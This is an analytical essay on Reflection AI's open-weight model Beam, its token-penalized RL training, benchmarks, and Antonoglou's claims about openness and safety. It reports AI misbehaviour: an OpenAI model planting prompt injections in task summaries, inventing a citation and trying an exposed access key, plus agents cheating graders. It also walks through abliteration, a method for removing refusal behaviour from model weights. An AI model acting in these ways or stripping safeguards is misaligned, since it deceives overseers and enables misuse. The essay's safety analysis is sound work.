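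On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the base model scored 49.2% and the finished Beam scored 81.6%. Part of that gap comes from learning the format for using tools, and the two tests did not use identical set-ups. The RL run provides better evidence of what training added. Beam saw no web-search tasks for more than half of the run, yet its score on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure information online, rose from 50.1% to 57.9%. Skills learned on mathematics and code had carried over to web search, an encouraging result for a company hoping to move from coding to general agents.

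### The token penalty

Reflection's main selling point for Beam is that it finishes tasks in fewer tokens than similar models, which makes each task cheaper. Reflection trained for this by penalizing the model for every token it used. In *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026), Antonoglou explained that a model penalized naively "will just learn to not solve the task", because writing less is easier than doing the work. His remedy was a very large amount of RL, after which the model learns both to solve the task and to be brief.

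A made-up example shows both effects. Let

reward = success − λ × tokens

where success is 1 or 0 and λ is 0.02 per thousand tokens.

| Behaviour | Chance of success | Tokens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up at once | 0% | 500 | −0.01 |
| Weak model, full attempt | 10% | 20,000 | −0.30 |
| Strong model, full attempt | 80% | 20,000 | 0.40 |
| Strong model, concise attempt | 80% | 10,000 | 0.60 |
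| Strong model, rushed attempt | 15% | 2,000 | 0.11 |

Giving up is the weak model's best option. Once it has learned to give up, it no longer produces the occasional successes from which it could have learned a better strategy. For the strong model, trying is clearly better than giving up, and trying concisely is better still. A rushed attempt loses too much accuracy. With these numbers, a full attempt beats giving up only when the chance of success is above 39%.

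GRPO makes this problem worse. When every attempt in a group fails, the attempts differ only in length, so training favours the shortest one.

"A lot of RL" can't be the whole answer, because RL also teaches the weak model to quit. Three other parts of the recipe probably mattered. Reflection began with a short phase of supervised training on good solutions, and it dropped tasks on which nearly every attempt failed. It also gave the model an effort setting that fixed the token budget for each attempt, so that Beam could learn to be brief or thorough as requested. An attempt that ran out of budget received no reward for correctness. Attempts that the judge flagged for cheating were still penalized for the tokens they used, so a long cheat scored worse than an immediate failure.

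Marshall asked what Beam had given up for shorter answers, and Antonoglou replied, "You don't give up anything." That is too strong, because the final model still scores higher on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, when it is told to use more effort, reaching 41% at the highest setting tested. RL did make the model more efficient, so Beam solves more tasks than the pre-RL model at the same length and needs fewer tokens for the same score.

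### How good is Beam?

Early in 2026 Antonoglou told Turing Post that the company wanted its first models to be the best open models available. By October it had lowered that target. *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) names as Beam's rival a model that was no longer the best from its maker, the Chinese lab Z.ai, since the technical report also lists GLM-5.3. The scores below come from that report. Kimi K3 is from Moonshot, another Chinese lab.

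| | Beam | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (billions) | 23 | 40 | 104 | 16 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long software tasks) | 43.3 | 44.0 | 68.0 | 74.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 80.1 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 90.6 |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 39.3 | 26.2 | 46.7 | 54.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (expert questions) | 36.0 | 40.5 | 46.9 | 39.1 |
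| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 90.6 | 91.2 | 93.5 | 90.9 |

Beam and GLM-5.2 are close. Of the 14 tests with a score for both, Beam scores higher on six and GLM-5.2 on eight. Kimi K3 scores higher than Beam on all 15 tests where they can be compared, though it uses more than four times as many parameters per token. Reflection acknowledges that Kimi K3 is ahead on raw capability and says Beam's advantage is efficiency.

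DeepSeek V4.1 Flash uses fewer parameters per token than Beam and still scores higher on eight of ten tests. Antonoglou told Marshall that Beam compares favourably with it on efficiency, but Marshall points out that Reflection left DeepSeek out of its chart of scores against tokens used. Reflection estimates computation per token from the active parameters. By that method, Beam would have to finish a task in about two-thirds of DeepSeek's tokens to match DeepSeek's computation.

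Reflection's claim that Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power of GLM-5.2 is easier to believe. Beam's fewer active parameters account for a factor of 1.7, so it would also need to use roughly half as many tokens, which is plausible after a month of training under a token penalty.

Independent evidence of Beam's efficiency is encouraging but limited. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, said early signs pointed to Beam using unusually few tokens for an open model of its ability. Antonoglou has cited this remark, but the full post, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Reflection's Beam model draws an independent token-efficiency verdict* (2026), shows that Artificial Analysis made it on 5 October, while it was still testing Beam and before the weights were released. Artificial Analysis' later *Comparison of Models* gives the remark some support, ranking Beam behind only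 two OpenAI models, on their low-effort settings, for speed per task. Time per task also depends on the hardware and on how fast the provider serves the model, so it measures token use only indirectly. The same comparison ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra highest for intelligence.

Beam does better against other Western open-weight models. It beats Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on every coding test they share. However, Meta released the larger Muse Spark Open the day before Beam's weights came out and called it the most capable American open-weight model to date. So Meta already had a candidate to fill the gap that Antonoglou said only Reflection was positioned to fill.

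### How much of AlphaGo is in Beam?

Antonoglou sees a close resemblance between AlphaGo and Beam. He told Turing Post that AlphaGo already had today's training phases, with learning from human games corresponding to pre-training and the RL that followed to post-training. AlphaGo's team also had human testers who reported its mistakes, and it trained at a scale that was unusual for the time. All of this carries over to Beam, as does the basic idea of learning by trial and error.

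None of this is unique to Reflection, though. DeepSeek reached large-scale RL on language models without a team from AlphaGo. In work on DeepSeek-R1 published in January 2025, it trained a base model by rewarding little more than correct final answers. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%, and it began producing long chains of reasoning without having been shown examples. DeepSeek's influence on Beam is easier to document than AlphaZero's. Besides the learning rule, Reflection adapted DeepSeek's way of balancing work between experts and a method for keeping training consistent with how the model samples its words.

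Beam's RL samples whole attempts and compares them, rather than using tree search, the part of AlphaGo that Antonoglou describes as the engine of improvement. DeepSeek had tried tree search for R1, citing AlphaGo and AlphaZero as inspiration, and reported that it failed. A Go position has at most a few hundred legal moves, but a model writing text can choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, so the tree grows far faster. When DeepSeek capped the number of branches, the search got stuck on mediocre answers. Tree search also needs a value function to judge which partial answers are promising, and DeepSeek found that function very hard to train. DeepSeek concluded that search could still help a trained model answer questions, but did not conclude that it could drive repeated self-improvement as it had in Go.

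Beam's training may include a looser version of the idea. The token penalty trains Beam to reach an answer with less reasoning, much as AlphaZero's network learned to anticipate its search. Reflection also trained two specialist models, one for agent tasks and one for safe behaviour, and combined their abilities in Beam by training it to match their probabilities for each token of its own attempts. That looks a little like AlphaZero's network imitating its search, but other labs use the same general technique, and people who had not worked on AlphaGo could have come up with everything in Beam's recipe. The background's influence is clearer in the decision to use twice as many GPU-days for RL as for pre-training, and in investors' willingness to fund it.

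## What does he say about openness, safety and general AI, and do the claims hold?

Reflection's other founding bet was on open models, but it argued for them publicly only later. Turing Post's (2026) analysis of the company notes that Lightspeed's announcement in March 2025 did not mention openness. By October 2025 Reflection was promising "frontier open intelligence accessible to all". Antonoglou made his fullest case for openness in his Turing Post interview of early 2026. His statements below come from that interview unless dated otherwise.

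### Does openness make models safer?

He argues that research moves faster when scientists can test and build on each other's models, and that the models become safer because testers will find their blind spots. He compares this to open-source software, where "more eyes are on the code". Reflection AI made the same safety argument when it announced its funding in October 2025, according to eeNews Europe.

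Beam is a good example of the first point because Reflection trained it with a variant of a learning rule that DeepSeek had published. The history of Go programs supports part of the second. Researchers could train attacking programs against KataGo because anyone can download it, while DeepMind never released the original AlphaZero. But KataGo's developers then trained it on the positions those attackers had exploited, and new attackers still won, so outsiders can find a fault without anyone knowing how to fix it.

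For open weights to improve safety, outsiders also have to test the models. In July 2026 the cloud company Ubicloud wrote that independent safety studies of open-weight models "barely exist". It commissioned one, *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which found that Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8 withstood attacks better than all three open models. A vendor's study is weak evidence about which model is safest. The shortage of other studies is a bigger problem for Antonoglou's argument, because anyone could have downloaded these models and tested them.

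Ksenia Se, who interviewed him for Turing Post, raised the harder case of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. It had recently become known for doing things its users did not want. Antonoglou replied that OpenClaw "was a good thing" and an example of openness working correctly, because it had shown the public that agents with access to a computer can surprise even a world expert. He said people inside the big labs already knew this but had not shared it, and that researchers were now working on the problem.

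He is probably right that people learn faster from public failures than from private ones. But OpenClaw is software that connects to a language model, which can be closed, so its failures are weak evidence on whether to release a model's weights. Closed labs can also share warnings without releasing their models. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of misbehaviour by its models and said it would publish such reports sooner, even before it had explained or fixed the problem. Those cases came from the previous six months, so Antonoglou's complaint about secrecy had some basis.

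The software comparison has a bigger problem: it covers accidents much better than misuse. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, the maintainers publish a fix, and users install it because the flaw threatens them. An OpenClaw user who doesn't want to lose files has the same reason to update. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack has no reason to replace a compliant model with a safer one, and the developer can't take the old copy back.

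Users can also remove safeguards themselves. One way is to fine-tune the model on examples of compliance. Another, called abliteration, needs no further training. The user runs the model on requests that it refuses and on harmless ones that it answers, and averages its internal activations (lists of numbers) for each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction r that roughly represents refusal. The user then removes that direction from every activation x:

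x − (x · r) r

In a model with only two numbers per activation, if r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 10), then x · r is 11, and subtracting 11r leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along r. The user can also make this change permanent by building it into the weights. Reflection AI treats this as an unsolved problem. In *Member of Technical Staff*, an advertisement for safety researchers, the company lists resistance to abliteration and fine-tuning attacks among the research problems that matter most for open weights. Deutscher reported that it released tools with Beam that measure how customization changes the model's guardrails. These tools help a careful developer notice damage, but they don't stop anyone from causing it on purpose.

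According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the UK-led International AI Safety Report has warned that future open-weight releases are likely to help even moderately skilled people carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot tried to reduce this risk by removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data instead of adding refusals. Filtering may not remove the ability to hack, though, because much of it presumably comes from general programming skill.

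Thinking Machines, which also releases open models, is researching whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* calls safe open models public goods but acknowledges that release is irreversible, so it proposes releasing models in stages and giving defenders time to prepare.

Defenders of open weights have a good reply. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, August 2025), Ben Brooks accepts that users can undo refusals, "sometimes with trivial ease", and that withdrawing a dangerous model may be impossible. He still argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only on reasonably firm evidence that it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce.

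This argument is persuasive for Beam. FutureSearch puts it tenth among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index, so an attacker who couldn't get Beam could download something stronger. But the argument works only while Reflection is behind. Antonoglou wants Reflection to eventually build the best models in the world, and an attacker would have no equal substitute for such a model. The argument can also be used to justify a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last.

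### "The only frontier lab truly committed to open science"

Antonoglou told Turing Post that Reflection believes it is "the only frontier lab truly committed to open science". He said that labs stopped publishing after ChatGPT and that "there's like nothing out there now". When he said this, Reflection had no public models or datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Its research page mostly listed papers its staff wrote in earlier jobs.

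Laskin had been more specific, telling TechCrunch in October 2025 that Reflection would release weights but keep its datasets and full training pipelines largely private. Beam's release roughly matched this plan. The weights are available under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell them. Reflection also published a detailed technical report, versions that need less memory, and training "recipes", which Deutscher describes as code templates for customizing Beam. The complete pre-training data and the pipeline that produced the model remain private, as Turing Post notes in an update to its analysis.

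This is only partly open science by Antonoglou's own standard, which is that researchers should be able to test and validate each other's work. They can use the weights to test how Beam behaves, but without the data they can't repeat the training or properly check whether it included benchmark questions.

Other developers release more. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the training data and code for its OLMo models along with the weights. Se raised the institute in the interview but set it aside because it is not a business. *K2-V2* (2025), from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes another fully open model. The *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* comes with a complete training recipe, although INTELLECT 3 starts from another lab's base model.

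None of these was among the most capable models of its time, so Antonoglou could say that their developers are not frontier labs. But then he would have to explain why Reflection counts as one and DeepSeek doesn't. DeepSeek also releases weights and publishes its methods, and he calls the Chinese open models frontier models. The claim is wrong as he stated it, but Reflection does now share much more about its main model than OpenAI or Anthropic share about theirs.

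### Who gets to control AI

Se asked Antonoglou what worried him as a builder of powerful systems. He said his main concern was that most people were losing access to the technology while power concentrated in the closed labs. He feels "almost a moral obligation" to build models that other researchers can use. He said open weights give companies and governments a chance to own their AI and "control their fate".

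Laskin makes the ownership argument more absolutely. "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open," he said when Reflection announced Beam, according to Constantin. Reflection AI goes further on its research page, saying that openness ensures the power of superintelligence "is not captured by a few".

People outside Reflection share the worry. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) takes the dangers of misuse seriously but objects that a few private companies are coming to decide who can work on frontier AI and what research they can do. He compares AI to railroads and electricity, which the rest of an economy depends on.

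Unlike customers of a closed model, anyone who has downloaded Beam's open weights can keep running the model if Reflection raises its prices, changes its policies or goes out of business, and doesn't have to send data to anyone. But this protects organizations more than individuals, because running Beam takes a powerful server. Its weights fill about 250 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter.

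It also doesn't free customers from the companies that supply computing power. Reflection itself trains on Nvidia hardware rented from SpaceX, and after the first three months either side can end that deal with 90 days' notice. If the deal ended, customers would keep the current Beam but might wait a long time for the next one.

The ownership argument doesn't favour Beam over its Chinese rivals either, because a company that downloads Kimi K3 controls its copy just as fully. The company needs another reason to prefer Beam, such as distrust of how a Chinese lab trained its model, or a government customer that insists on an American one. Kosner, in *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*, a profile for Reflection's investor Sequoia, writes of open models "the West can own", but Europeans may not see an American model as their own. The think tank CFG wants the EU to direct some of its roughly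 €2 trillion a year in public procurement to European open-weight developers, and to allow more openness where developers have demonstrated more safety.

Antonoglou has a large commercial interest in this argument. At Davos in January 2026, he told Alex Heath that Reflection hoped to release "the most powerful open-weight model in the world" that year. They also discussed the company's plan to sell "sovereign AI" to businesses and nations, according to Heath (2026), in *Inside Reflection*. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, reports that Reflection had deals with several US government agencies by October. This commercial interest helps explain why he stresses control by firms and states, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

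In her analysis for Turing Post, published before Beam came out, Se wrote that Reflection was entering the market "with rhetoric more than delivery". She also warned that if governments became its main customers, Reflection might turn into a research arm of the US state. That would conflict with the company's original aim of spreading power more widely.

In the interview, she told Antonoglou that Nathan Lambert, a prominent advocate of open models, does not use them himself. Antonoglou agreed that people want the best model available, and said this would change once open models came close to the frontier. He also said that adoption is the only metric that matters. By that measure, Beam's release has not yet done much to spread power, and should be judged by how many organizations come to rely on it.

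### General AI as an engineering problem

Antonoglou defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an agent that uses software on a computer and "can really do what a human can do". He thinks the field already has most of the ingredients for this and needs better engineering and combinations of existing methods. He allows that other goals might need breakthroughs, such as new architectures or learning algorithms.

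This definition is easier to test than most, but it is modest. It leaves out physical work and does not say which human the agent has to match. Se had also asked him to define superintelligence, and he didn't. He described AGI as like "a productivity tool", whereas Reflection AI gave its mission as building "open superintelligence" for all in an advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff* (January 2026). The difference affects his safety argument, because giving everyone a productivity tool is much easier to defend than giving everyone a superintelligence.

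In January 2025 Antonoglou told Sequoia that agents still fell short in planning, learning in context and reliability. Planning has improved the most. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, started with vending machines and moved on to shops and cafés. A lead agent acts as chief executive and hands purchasing, logistics and customer messages to other agents. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that these agents hire staff and pass labour inspections with no human decision-maker. Petersson has an interest in making this sound impressive, but running a café for months takes a lot of planning.

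Learning in context means using information from the current task without changing the model's weights. Models can now take in far more of this information, up to a million tokens for Beam. On longer tasks, an agent writes a summary of its work so that a later instance can continue. Antonoglou expected engineering solutions of this kind, but this one has created a new kind of failure. Pearl reports that in 27 cases during training, an unreleased OpenAI model wrote prompt injections (instructions planted in text to steer whichever model reads it) into such summaries. OpenAI also disclosed other cases, including an invented citation and an attempt to use an exposed access key.

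Reliability is therefore the weakest of the three. Agents also still fail at much ordinary office work, as the AutomationBench scores of Beam and its rivals show. So far, progress fits Antonoglou's view that engineering can take agents most of the way to his kind of AGI. But he defines AGI by what an agent can do, and OpenAI's cases are about whether a capable agent does what its users want. It is less clear that similar but better engineering will fix agents that don't.

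### What Reflection has done about safety

In January 2026, Reflection was looking for someone to run its red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The open position suggests that the safety team was young, though someone may already have been doing the work. Beam's weights came out nine months later.

Besides using a specialist model to teach Beam safe behaviour, Reflection red-teamed it before release and published an Open Safety Framework and a separate safety report. The company's later advertisement shows what it wants staff to test, but not how well Beam performs. Staff are meant to test for help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. A second set of tests covers more than 15 kinds of everyday harm, including fraud and self-harm, and checks whether Beam refuses too many innocent requests. Staff are also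 meant to check that safe behaviour survives in the compressed versions.

Some of these protections depend on who runs the model. On its own servers, Reflection can use classifiers, small models that check requests, reasoning and answers for signs of misuse. It wants other companies that host Beam to use them too. Someone running Beam privately can leave them out, and Reflection would not see how that person used the model.

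The most concrete public test was a trial with Andon Labs in which Beam ran a real vending business. Andon Labs uses such trials to find safety problems before they can cause widespread harm (*Safety Report August 2025*). Beam refused a request for a flamethrower but fell for a fake firing. The refusal is reassuring but was fairly easy, since the request was plainly dangerous. The fake firing required Beam to doubt what it was told and check it. An agent that can't do this is risky to trust with money or staff, even if it refuses every harmful request. One trial can't show how often Beam makes such mistakes.

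Antonoglou does not seem to have discussed misalignment or loss of control at any length in public. When Se asked about his concerns, he talked about concentrated power. He came closest when he remarked that agents like OpenClaw can do things their users didn't expect, which he treated as a problem that an open research community would solve. According to the advertisement, every model must meet Reflection's risk thresholds before release, so the company accepts in principle that it might have to hold one back. He has not said publicly what result would persuade him to do that.
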